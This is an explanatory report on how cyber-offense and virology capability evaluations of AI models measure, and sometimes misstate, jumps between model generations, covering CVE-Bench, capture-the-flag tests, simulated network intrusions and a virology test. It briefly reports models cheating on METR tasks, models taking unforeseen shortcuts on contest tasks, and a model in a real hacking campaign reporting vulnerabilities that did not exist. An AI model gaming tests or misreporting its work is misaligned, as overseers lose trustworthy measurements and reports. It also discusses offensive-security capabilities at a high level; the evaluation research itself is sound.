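By 2026, open models no longer scored zero. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on a corrected version of CVE-Bench, using the same simple agent for each. Per attempt, the models exploited 13 to 18% of the flaws without the description and 16 to 26% with it. With 16 attempts at each flaw, the best model, Kimi-K2.5, exploited 20% without the description and 37.5% with it.

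Without the description, Kimi-K2.5 succeeded 18.3% of the time in a single attempt, and retrying hardly helped. It solved the same few tasks almost every time and never solved the others, as one would expect if it could not do some part of the harder tasks. If its failures had been random and equally likely on every task, 16 attempts would have raised its success rate to about 96%. The description helped with some of the harder tasks, but the model still failed on 25 of the 40 flaws, so finding the flaw was not the only difficulty.

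However, the missing component may have been outside the model. Fan's group built a system that analyzes an agent's failed attempts and rewrites its prompts, tools and reference material before trying again. With the same limit of 16 attempts, it raised Kimi-K2.5's score from 20% to 37.5% without the description and from 37.5% to 45% with it.

OpenAI runs its models on 34 of the 40 tasks, using the original version of the test. It gives them neither the description nor the application's source code, and measures the success rate per attempt. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking scores higher on this measure than GPT-5.2 Thinking but lower than GPT-5.3-Codex.

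That order doesn't show how many of the flaws each model exploited, so it leaves open whether finding the flaw was still the main obstacle. A rise since GPT-4o wouldn't be evidence of another jump either, because several generations came out in between. The newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of the flaws, since all of them became public in 2024. OpenAI's experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward, so even a high score would be little evidence that a model could exploit hardened software such as an operating system.

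Later results also provide some evidence on whether context length matters. In November 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did significantly better on CVE-Bench than the company's earlier models, and attributed this to the model's ability to keep working after filling its context window. OpenAI expected this ability to help with finding flaws, which involves running many commands and trying many approaches. When Irregular tested the same model on its own challenges without making full use of that ability, the model performed about as well as GPT-5 or slightly worse. This is consistent with the gain coming from the ability to work for longer, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tests were different.

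## 2024–2026: How tests understated the older models

Researchers nearly doubled Kimi-K2.5's score on CVE-Bench without the flaw descriptions by rewriting the agent around the model, which stayed the same. If they had introduced the better agent along with a new model, readers would probably have attributed the whole gain to the model. A test change is an apparent jump of this kind, in which the newer model does better partly or wholly because evaluators gave it better tools, prompts or budgets.

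Tests can understate a model's abilities without anyone making an obvious mistake. Evaluators give a model a few basic tools and a tight limit on its actions, and it scores near zero. They publish the score, and readers take it as a measure of what the model can do. Over the following months, other people build better agents, and evaluators test the next model in one of those. It succeeds. Unless somebody runs the older model in the same agent, nobody learns that it could have done much of the task too.

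Refusals can have the same effect. Suppose a model refuses a hacking task in 60% of runs and succeeds in half of the others, for a score of 20%. A successor that is no more capable but refuses in only 10% of runs would score 45%.

### Dividing a rise between model and agent

Calculating how much of a rise in scores is due to the model requires four scores, from two models each tested in the same two agents. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports all four for two generations of Anthropic's Sonnet model. The tasks are ordinary software engineering, but the calculation would be the same for hazardous ones.

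| Model | In SWE-Agent | In Confucius Code Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 43.6% | 52.7% |

Testing the older model in SWE-Agent and the newer one in Confucius Code Agent would show a rise of 10 points. The newer model accounts for 7.2 of those points if the two models are compared in Confucius Code Agent, but only 0.9 if they are compared in SWE-Agent, and the change of agent accounts for the rest. Both divisions are valid, because the newer model made much better use of the better agent, and 6.3 of the points appeared only when the two were combined.

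### InterCode-CTF

The best-documented case in security is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from a practice site for high-school students. The best published score rose from 40% to 95% in a little over a year. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI models' hacking abilities, achieved the last increase. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's method and lists the earlier results.

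| Study | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode's developers, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 |
| Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 |
| EnIGMA, an agent with interactive tools, September 2024 | not given | 72 of 100 |
| Turtayev and colleagues, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 |

These scores are hard to compare. Turtayev's team dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that no longer existed. Solving 40 tasks gives a score of 40% on the original 100 but 47% on the remaining 85. If EnIGMA's 72 solved tasks were all among those 85, it scored 85% on the reduced set. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) also lists EnIGMA among the studies that did not use repeated attempts, whereas Palisade's agent had five attempts at each task. In one category,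 the reported success rate rose from 0% (none of four tasks) to 100% (one of one).

Palisade's own experiments are more informative because they vary the model and the agent separately. The team first ran three models in a basic agent based on the original one. This agent allowed ten actions per task, showed the model only its last five actions and cut their results to 500 characters. With one attempt at each of the 85 tasks, GPT-4 solved 40, the newer GPT-4o solved 26 and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 49.

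Most of GPT-4o's gain came from improving the agent, some came from retrying, and very little came from using a stronger planner. With ten attempts per task in the basic agent, GPT-4o solved 43 tasks instead of 26. In the improved agent, it solved 79 with only five attempts per task. Having o1-preview do the planning added two more, for a total of 81.

The improved agent's score still depended partly on the model. It fell from 81 to 71 when the team replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except planning.

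None of the improvements was exotic. The agent wrote out its reasoning before each action, could see everything it had done so far, had common security tools installed and could take up to 30 actions. Under the original limit of ten actions, agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before they could submit it. Removing any one of the improvements the team tested cost between two and eight tasks, so none of those explains the gain by itself. (The team considered the written reasoning the most important change, but its list of removals did not include that one.)

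The InterCode-CTF result is not quite a false jump, because GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, well above near-total failure. Turtayev and colleagues mention a more extreme case. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, redesigned the agent for a test that Meta had published and raised the score on one kind of memory error from 5% to 100%, which showed that the original score was far below the models' limit.

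### How large the agent's share can be

Palisade's engineers improved their agent by hand, whereas Wei, Stroebl and colleagues tested how far a model could improve its own results on InterCode-CTF without outside help. They used one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt. With less than $36 of computing, they raised its success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. The most effective method was to have the model read its failed attempt and rewrite its instructions before trying again.

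Part of that gain comes from comparing one attempt with several, so only an attacker who can retry freely gets it, such as someone analysing a file on their own computer. For targets that don't allow retries, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured success in a single attempt and found that methods based on retrying no longer helped.

The choice of agent still affects recent models' scores. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) reports results on 70 matched tasks that involved attacking the core of an operating system. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 of them in the agent Claude Code and 20 in another agent, OpenCode. The difference came entirely from the Linux tasks, since on the 20 Windows tasks the model solved five in Claude Code and six in OpenCode.

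A better agent can't always make up for an older model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in which the best scores of three agents were 4,900, 4,600 and 4,300 points. The top two did far worse when they ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model. Researchers therefore have to measure the agent's share of a jump for each task and pair of models, and can't simply subtract an InterCode-CTF figure from a jump on another test.

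### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was about to succeed. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, so one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. For example, a run that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a failure under any lower cap.

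All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if the last doubling of its token budget raised its score by at least about 0.3 percentage points, which is a low bar. Even so, none of the scores showed the most a model could do.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling. Evaluators who tested that model at the smaller budget and an identical copy at the larger one would report a sixfold improvement.

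Newer models benefit more from a large token budget. According to AISI and Irregular, many earlier models soon stopped improving as the budget grew because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. Extra tokens mostly made their runs more expensive. From November 2025, the two organisations found models that could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

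Researchers compared model generations on the same tasks, counting a task as solvable if a model succeeded in at least two of five runs. The newer models' gains came from being able to solve more tasks, solving them more reliably, and using fewer tokens. The gains in solvable tasks and reliability were concentrated on the harder tasks.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needs millions. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models have the most room to outperform older ones.

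In AISI's estimates, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million per task widened the gap between one recent model and the frontier from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours. With the smaller budget, the model could complete tasks of about 40 minutes with 80% reliability, while the frontier was at about 2 hours. With the larger budget, the figures were 4 hours and 14 hours, which raised the ratio from 3 to 3.5. The larger budget also made the fitted trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper.

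On a single task, raising the token cap can make a jump disappear. Suppose the older model needs 8 million tokens and the newer one needs 2 million. With a cap of 2.5 million, the older model always fails and the newer one always succeeds. With a cap of 10 million, both succeed, and they differ only in how many tokens they use. If the newer model instead needs 20 million tokens and the older one can't do the task with any number of tokens, both models fail under either cap, and the test misses a real jump.

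To estimate time horizons, AISI runs models on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, its narrow cyber suite, with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time, and that without it recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple agent understate what models can do. Using the same cap for every model is a reasonable way to follow a trend, but the size of the gap between two generations still depends on the cap chosen.

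### Saturation, training exposure and cheating

AISI's second reason for the cap is saturation, which occurs when models score too close to a test's maximum for the test to distinguish between them. AISI's narrow suite contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

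Palisade's score of 81 out of 85 on InterCode-CTF left later models at most four more tasks to solve, so the test would hide almost any further jump. It is still useful for weaker models, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for small models that can run on local machines. Evaluators need harder tasks for the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. After such a change, an older model's score on the old suite can't be compared with a newer model's score on the new one.

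Training exposure, often called contamination, can make scores jump between equally capable models. Like the flaw descriptions in CVE-Bench, solutions to old contests are often public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Suppose two models can each solve 20% of a test unaided, but the newer one can also reproduce solutions from its training data for a random 30% of the tasks. It will score 44%, more than twice the older model's score.

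In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for this effect by entering three models in five live contests with previously unpublished tasks. The models solved 6.3% of those tasks, compared with 14.4% of tasks from contests held between 2017 and 2023. A public rating suggested that the two sets were broadly comparable in difficulty, but the rating is crude, and Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. They also told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning rather than anything they remembered about the task. Successes on the old tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, as one would expect if some answers came from memory, although the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

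Exposure distorts a comparison only if one model benefits more than another. In this study, each of the three models scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old tasks as in the live contests. The old tasks therefore exaggerated all three models' abilities by a similar factor, and the ranking stayed the same.

Palisade's team also worried about exposure. They asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that the tasks were probably just easy. Nine tasks can't explain a score of 81, but the check doesn't rule out exposure, because a model might remember a solution only after it starts work.

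A model can also cheat by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method, and evaluators then have to decide how to count those runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at a 50% success rate in three ways. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The middle estimate had a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because discarding runs left no data for several long tasks.

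METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent. The choice of rule therefore affects the newest model most, and could by itself determine whether the measured improvement is modest or enormous.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both models should attempt the same tasks, scored by the same rules. The set should leave out tasks that have become impossible and include some that the newer model still fails. Ideally, the tasks became public only after both models' training data ended.

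The tools, prompts and number of attempts should match as well. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents that do AI research, treats comparisons between agents as meaningful only under identical conditions, including budgets, prompts and access to web search. But identical conditions can still favour one model, for example if engineers developed the agent by fixing the newer model's failures. Running both models in both agents, as in the Sonnet comparison, would expose much of this problem, as would spending equal effort on finding good prompts for each model.

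*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends comparing generations at the same budgets over a wide range. The range should extend at least to the point where the older model stops improving, because below that point the cap may be causing its failures. However, equal numbers of tokens may not cost the same. Irregular's proposed measure, cost per success, better shows what an attacker could afford. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Testing a larger budget can be inexpensive, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average.

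Evaluators should also remove refusals from both models. For its June 2026 tests, OpenAI gave METR the final model of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals. If evaluators compared a version like that with an ordinary release of its predecessor, the difference in scores could reflect a change in willingness as well as ability. Released versions are the right ones to compare when measuring what an ordinary user can get a model to do, which is a separate question from whether ability jumped.

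Finally, someone has to rerun the older model under the new conditions, which is not always possible. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their test of memorized solutions because Anthropic had retired the original version. Once a model is unavailable, its old score may be the only evidence left. Unless exposure or cheating inflated that score, it is best read as a lower bound on what the model could do.

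## 2024–2025: Capture-the-flag contests and simulated network intrusion

In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI published capture-the-flag scores for a series of models, which went from solving almost none of the hardest tasks to solving most of them. OpenAI also changed the test several times during this period. AISI ran its own security tasks in these years, and a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested models on simulated networks. When the models failed there, the team gave them some of what they seemed to lack and tested them again.

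### OpenAI's contest scores

OpenAI took its tasks from human hacking competitions, and its in-house security expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. From o1-preview onwards, every collegiate and professional task requires at least two linked exploitation steps and can't be solved just by copying a textbook example. A model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in 10 or 12 attempts.

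The scores in the table come from system cards, the reports on testing that OpenAI publishes with its models: the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the September and December 2024 editions of the *o1 system card*, and the *o3 and o4-mini system card* (April 2025).

| Model | Attempts | High-school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, near-final version (September) | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
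| o1-preview, final version (September) | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, rescored (December) | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
| o1 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The early rows are weak evidence of how fast the models improved, because the test conditions changed between models. GPT-4o had 30 rounds of tool use per attempt, and o1-preview had 60. OpenAI also changed the set of tasks, from 172 for GPT-4o to "over a hundred" for o1-preview.

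o1-preview alone has three professional scores. The first two belong to different versions of the model. The final version did about as well as one without safety training, so the near-final version may have scored lower partly because it refused some tasks. The third score, 16%, came after OpenAI updated its evaluation method. OpenAI says the new results "differ slightly" from the old ones, but on the collegiate tasks the score went from 0% to 25%.

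Some of the early successes also required less skill than the task level suggests. In September 2024 OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini had solved most of their tasks through shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. One task was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough.

### The step from o1 to o3

The professional score then rose from 13% for o1 to 59% for o3 in about four months. The best earlier model on these tasks was o3-mini, a smaller model released between the two, which scored 21% according to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*. The rise from o3-mini to o3 was still 38 points.

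A change in the number of runs may account for a little of this. For o3, OpenAI ran each task 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). If this means that OpenAI chose the best 12 of the 16 runs, a success in any of the 16 would count. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 runs and a 56% chance in 16. This difference is far too small to explain a rise from 13% to 59%.

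The scores also count a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, so they don't mean that o3 usually succeeded the first time. If all the professional tasks were equally hard, o1's score would imply a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt, and o3's about 7.2%. The true averages are probably higher, because tasks vary in difficulty and a model solves the easy ones repeatedly.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to better tool use and better use of long runs. Earlier tests by METR support this explanation. In a basic agent, o1-preview made sensible plans but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. In a slightly adapted agent, it performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. METR thought that only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations. o1-preview therefore seems to have had much of the reasoning ability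 it needed before it could reliably act on its plans.

The jump seems more likely to reflect a gain in reliability than a new ability to use tools. o1 solved 46% of the high-school tasks with the same kind of tools, so it could already use them some of the time. Scores also rose at every level, by 43 points on high-school tasks, 55 on collegiate tasks and 46 on professional ones, which is what we would expect if the newer model were better at something nearly every task requires.

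Outside testing by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) also found mixed results. o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had failed and did better on the ones that both could solve. In total, o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and abandoned a strategy that was working.

Other developers' models were also becoming better at handling failure. Anthropic, which worked with Pattern Labs, reported in *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach, where earlier models had persisted with one that had failed. Better recovery can raise scores across a whole test without adding any particular hacking skill.

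### GPT-5 and the new test setup

Infosecurity Magazine reports a capture-the-flag score of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 in *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. This score is not comparable with o3's 59% because OpenAI rebuilt its capture-the-flag setup between the two models, so the lower number does not show whether GPT-5 was better than o3, worse or about the same.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published in the same month as GPT-5, dropped the high-school tasks because they had become too easy to be useful for assessing risk. Averages that include those tasks are therefore also hard to compare with later scores.

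Under the new setup, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is 49 points in three months, slightly more than the 46 points between o1 and o3. But the step from o1 to o3 is closer to a jump, because o1 started nearer to zero. The score rose about 4.5-fold in that step, compared with 2.8-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI released other models during both rises, including GPT-5-Codex during the second, and the rise from o3-mini to o3 was also only 2.8-fold.

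OpenAI attributed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's gains on CVE-Bench to its ability to keep working past a full context window. That ability would plausibly help in capture-the-flag contests too. If so, better tool use and longer runs explain much of the first rise, and still longer runs explain part of the second.

A high score might also come from practice on very similar tasks. To see how capable a malicious user could make its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version on high-school and collegiate contest tasks, along with others that were not in its tests. That version came within three percentage points of o3 on the capture-the-flag test. Some answers may also have been in o3's training data. OpenAI kept o3 from looking answers up online but couldn't prevent it from reproducing any it had memorized.

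Live contests largely avoid that problem. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025) entered GPT-5 in several elite competitions. It finished 25th in one of the year's hardest, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It solved mid- to senior-level tasks in 20 to 40 minutes.

GPT-5's contest placing and its 27% score on OpenAI's test can both be right. A contest ranks a competitor against people, many of whom solve only a few tasks, so a model can finish near the top and still leave much of the contest unsolved. The agents and tasks also differed. The placing is good evidence that GPT-5 did not rely only on memory, but it can't show how GPT-5 compares with o3, which didn't enter the same contest.

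### Cybench and AISI's tasks

*Cybench* (2024) consists of 40 tasks from past competitions. It measures a task's difficulty by how long human teams took to solve it, so evaluators can report how long the tasks a model solves took humans, as well as the share of tasks it solves. It also divides the tasks into subtasks, which allows partial credit.

In 2024, Cybench tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on capture-the-flag tasks. Without guidance, the models finished only tasks that the fastest human teams had solved within minutes. Counting partial credit raised their scores little on the hardest tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's task-by-task results include one reverse-engineering task on which none of the eight models earned any credit.

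The models also spent little time on the tasks. When guided through the subtasks, GPT-4o took 171 minutes over all 40 tasks, or about four minutes each, and o1-preview took 454 minutes, or about eleven each. Models read and type much faster than people, so these times are not directly comparable with human ones. But they are short for problems that take human teams hours, and a model that can't make use of more time is unlikely to solve problems that need it.

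Models have since improved over several generations, and the strongest now solve nearly all of Cybench, so it can no longer measure a jump between them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers a longer period. Models could complete 9% of AISI's tasks at apprentice level, the second of its four levels of difficulty, in late 2023, just over 10% in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. Developers released many models over that period, and these figures do not show that any one generation was responsible for the rise.

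In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete one of its expert-level tasks. AISI designed these tasks for people with over ten years of experience, although the UK government's announcement says "up to 10 years". Models' scores on them were still rising a year later.

However, a smooth average can hide jumps on individual tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and each new model generation always solves one more task that earlier generations never solved. The average rises by a steady ten percentage points per generation, even though the success rate on each task jumps from 0% to 100%. OpenAI and AISI mostly publish averages, which can't rule out such jumps.

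The contest scores are best described as a steep slope. The step from o1 to o3 comes closest to a jump, and could surprise someone who had looked only at o1's score. But o3 also made large gains on easier tasks, where o1 was already succeeding, and the causes OpenAI gives for the improvement would make a model more reliable at almost anything.

### OpenAI's first simulated networks

o3 solved 59% of the professional contest tasks, but at the time it couldn't complete either of OpenAI's two simulated networks. One imitated a small online retailer's systems, and the other, which OpenAI had deliberately made easier, had only two machines.

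OpenAI gave its models either the goal alone, the goal and a rough plan, or code that solved part of the attack. It did 30 runs per condition on the retailer's network and 16 on the smaller one. No model completed either network with the goal alone or with the plan. Both o3 and o4-mini completed the two networks with fairly high accuracy when given the code.

Records of intermediate milestones show where the difficulty lay. On the retailer's network, models with only the goal didn't get far. The plan took o3 and o4-mini much further, until they had to get their own code to run on the web server, and there they stopped. The supplied code got them past that point. This is roughly the direct test for a missing component. (The milestones are a rough measure, since OpenAI left out some that it couldn't detect automatically.)

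The older models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, did worse on the retailer's network even with the code, which they didn't always read properly. o3 was therefore better than o1 at using supplied code, but both scored zero unaided, so that score alone didn't show the improvement.

### The Incalmo experiment

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic team, ran a larger version of the same kind of test on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One reproduced the network from the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and another was based on the attack on the operator of the Colonial Pipeline. The task was to steal all the critical data in nine of the networks and to reach the machines that control physical equipment in the other. A model partly succeeded if it achieved at least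 one goal, such as stealing one file, and fully succeeded if it achieved them all.

The team first gave three models a command line, common attack tools and five attempts at each of the ten networks. The only success was one run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of 25 files. The team also tried PentestGPT, a system in which a person types the commands a model suggests, and it achieved nothing. OpenAI's safeguards prevented the team from testing o1.

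To find out why the models failed, the researchers mapped each attack as a set of stages linked by actions and examined every command that the models issued on two of the networks. Depending on the model, 28% to 81% of commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as attempts to guess passwords where that couldn't work. Another 9% to 32% were relevant but contained mistakes. Of the 235 commands that were relevant and correct, 229 only found machines on the network.

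Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, software that sits between the model and the network. The model gives a general instruction, such as to scan a network or move from one machine to another, and Incalmo's action planner turns it into specific commands and runs them. Two other services record what the model has discovered and provide it with the available routes through the network. The team tested six models with Incalmo, again with five attempts at each network, of up to 75 minutes each.

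| What the models had | Networks with at least partial success | Networks with full success |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the action planner | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The table counts a network as a success if any model managed it in any attempt, so the figures overstate how reliably models succeeded. Only one model fully succeeded in all five attempts at a network, and only one other did so in four out of five. The command-line test also included fewer models. The main result holds despite these limitations, because even small models with Incalmo did far better than large ones without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of 25 files with the command line, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stole all 25 with Incalmo.

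The clearest comparison is on the Equifax network, where four models reached more than 99% of the attack's 246 stages with Incalmo. Without it, all four got stuck at the start, reaching only 0.8%, or about two stages. This suggests a missing component more than general unreliability.

### What Incalmo supplied

The models needed more than correct commands. They also needed something to combine small actions into larger ones. In the version without the action planner, they could choose from 19 ready-made actions, including working exploits, and they still had the two services, but none of the six models achieved a single goal.

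Combining actions makes the task shorter as well as easier. If an attack takes 100 commands and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the attack in about 0.6% of runs. If software bundles every ten commands into one request, and the model gets each request right 95% of the time, it will complete the attack in about 60% of runs. Some of Incalmo's effect could have come from this, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of supplying a missing component from that of improving reliability as clearly as it seems to.

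Incalmo also handled much of the attack, including choosing the exploits, storing the results and finding the routes. Singer and colleagues compared models with each other and with reduced versions of Incalmo, but their main tests don't include a simple script that scans everything, breaks into whatever it can and copies what it finds. Comparing the models with such a script would have shown how much planning they contributed. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the research that the team built some of the tools with these networks in mind. The attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, and no defenders were present.

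The models seem to have done some of the planning themselves, because they sometimes got it wrong. On the one network where all six failed, they needed to scan again from inside, and the best of them became distracted by other targets. On other networks they often stole one file and stopped, although they could have used Incalmo to find more routes to try. A longer time limit might not have helped a model that stopped early, although AISI found that models generally got further with more computing on its own ranges, including The Last Ones.

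### A newer model without the toolkit

If the older models lacked a component, a later model that had acquired it should succeed without Incalmo. Anthropic tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Its January 2026 post reports that the model could now succeed on a minority of the networks with only a command line and standard, freely available tools, and that it could steal all of the simulated personal data on the Equifax network. Security researcher Bruce Schneier quotes the post in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026).

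Anthropic also published a comparison of the old and new models' runs on that network. With the command line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched its own machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without finding the network it was supposed to attack. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network, identified a well-documented flaw from 2017 without looking it up, and wrote a working exploit for it. The older model had completed the same attack when Incalmo handled those steps.

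Anthropic concludes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had the strategic reasoning but lacked the technical knowledge and independent problem-solving. This is mostly convincing, although a model that gives up before finding its target also has a strategic weakness. Incalmo may have hidden that weakness by giving the model a short list of sensible actions.

The change was also less abrupt than comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Sonnet 4.5 suggests. Anthropic released several models between the two, and the comparison doesn't show which one first acquired the skill. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that Anthropic deliberately improved Sonnet 4.5's security abilities to help defenders find and fix flaws. Sonnet 4.5 matched or surpassed Claude Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, at finding vulnerabilities and other security skills.

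Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also unreliable, succeeding in two of five attempts on the Equifax network. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in none of five. If the two models were equally able and two of the ten runs succeeded, there would be a 22% chance that both successes came from Sonnet 4.5. The run records are much stronger evidence than the scores that Sonnet 4.5 is more capable, because it wrote a working exploit and the older model never got far enough to try.

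A missing component explains the jump on simulated networks better than the jump in the contests. On the networks, older models stopped at one part of the attack and got past it when a toolkit did that part for them. Sonnet 4.5 got past it without the toolkit on some networks. But that part required several skills, and Sonnet 4.5 had only some of them. It still couldn't make meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks Anthropic tested.

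Real attackers can provide the software and human help that a model needs. In a 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, people chose the targets and AI carried out much of the attack using a variety of tools. The model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and people routinely checked its work. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* concludes that models were already useful to attackers who gave them suitable software and human help, but still lacked the robustness and strategic coherence to run a whole campaign alone.

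## 2025: Virology troubleshooting above expert level

A language model needs a person to do the laboratory work, so the danger depends on how much its advice helps that person. In April 2025 o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a new test of such advice, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety. Models had been outscoring the typical expert for about a year before anyone measured it, which made the improvement look more sudden than it was.

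### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test has 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. To write them, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Together, 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, along with some virology that it considered too hazardous.

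The aim was to measure tacit knowledge, which *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes as knowledge that people can't easily put into words. For example, an experienced baker can often look at a failed loaf and tell why it failed, even if no recipe explains it. A written test can cover that skill, but it can't cover the baker's feel for kneading, which comes only from practice and which Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge.

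A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture of the result, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The Center for AI Safety divides the knowledge involved into fundamental, tacit and visual. A fundamental question might be about how a standard method works, a tacit one about a problem that researchers usually learn to solve by talking to colleagues, and a visual one about what a picture of a sample shows.

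In the multiple-response version, the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list. A single wrong or missing choice means no credit for the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes this rule for a later edition of the test, which has four to ten statements per question. Someone who tossed a coin for each of five statements would get the question right about 3% of the time.

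SecureBio gave virologists questions in their stated specialties and let them use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered.

### Why the experts scored so low

Virologists can average 22.1% and still be right about most things in their own field, because the scoring is all-or-nothing. If each question has five statements, and a test-taker judges each one correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, then the experts' average corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, and o3's score to 85%. Under this scoring rule, a difference of 11 percentage points per statement is enough to double the score.

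The test's answers also reflect a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying it. SecureBio thinks the models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists, scattered across papers, forums and patents. If so, o3's responses resemble the pooled answers of a group of virologists more than those of a single, better virologist.

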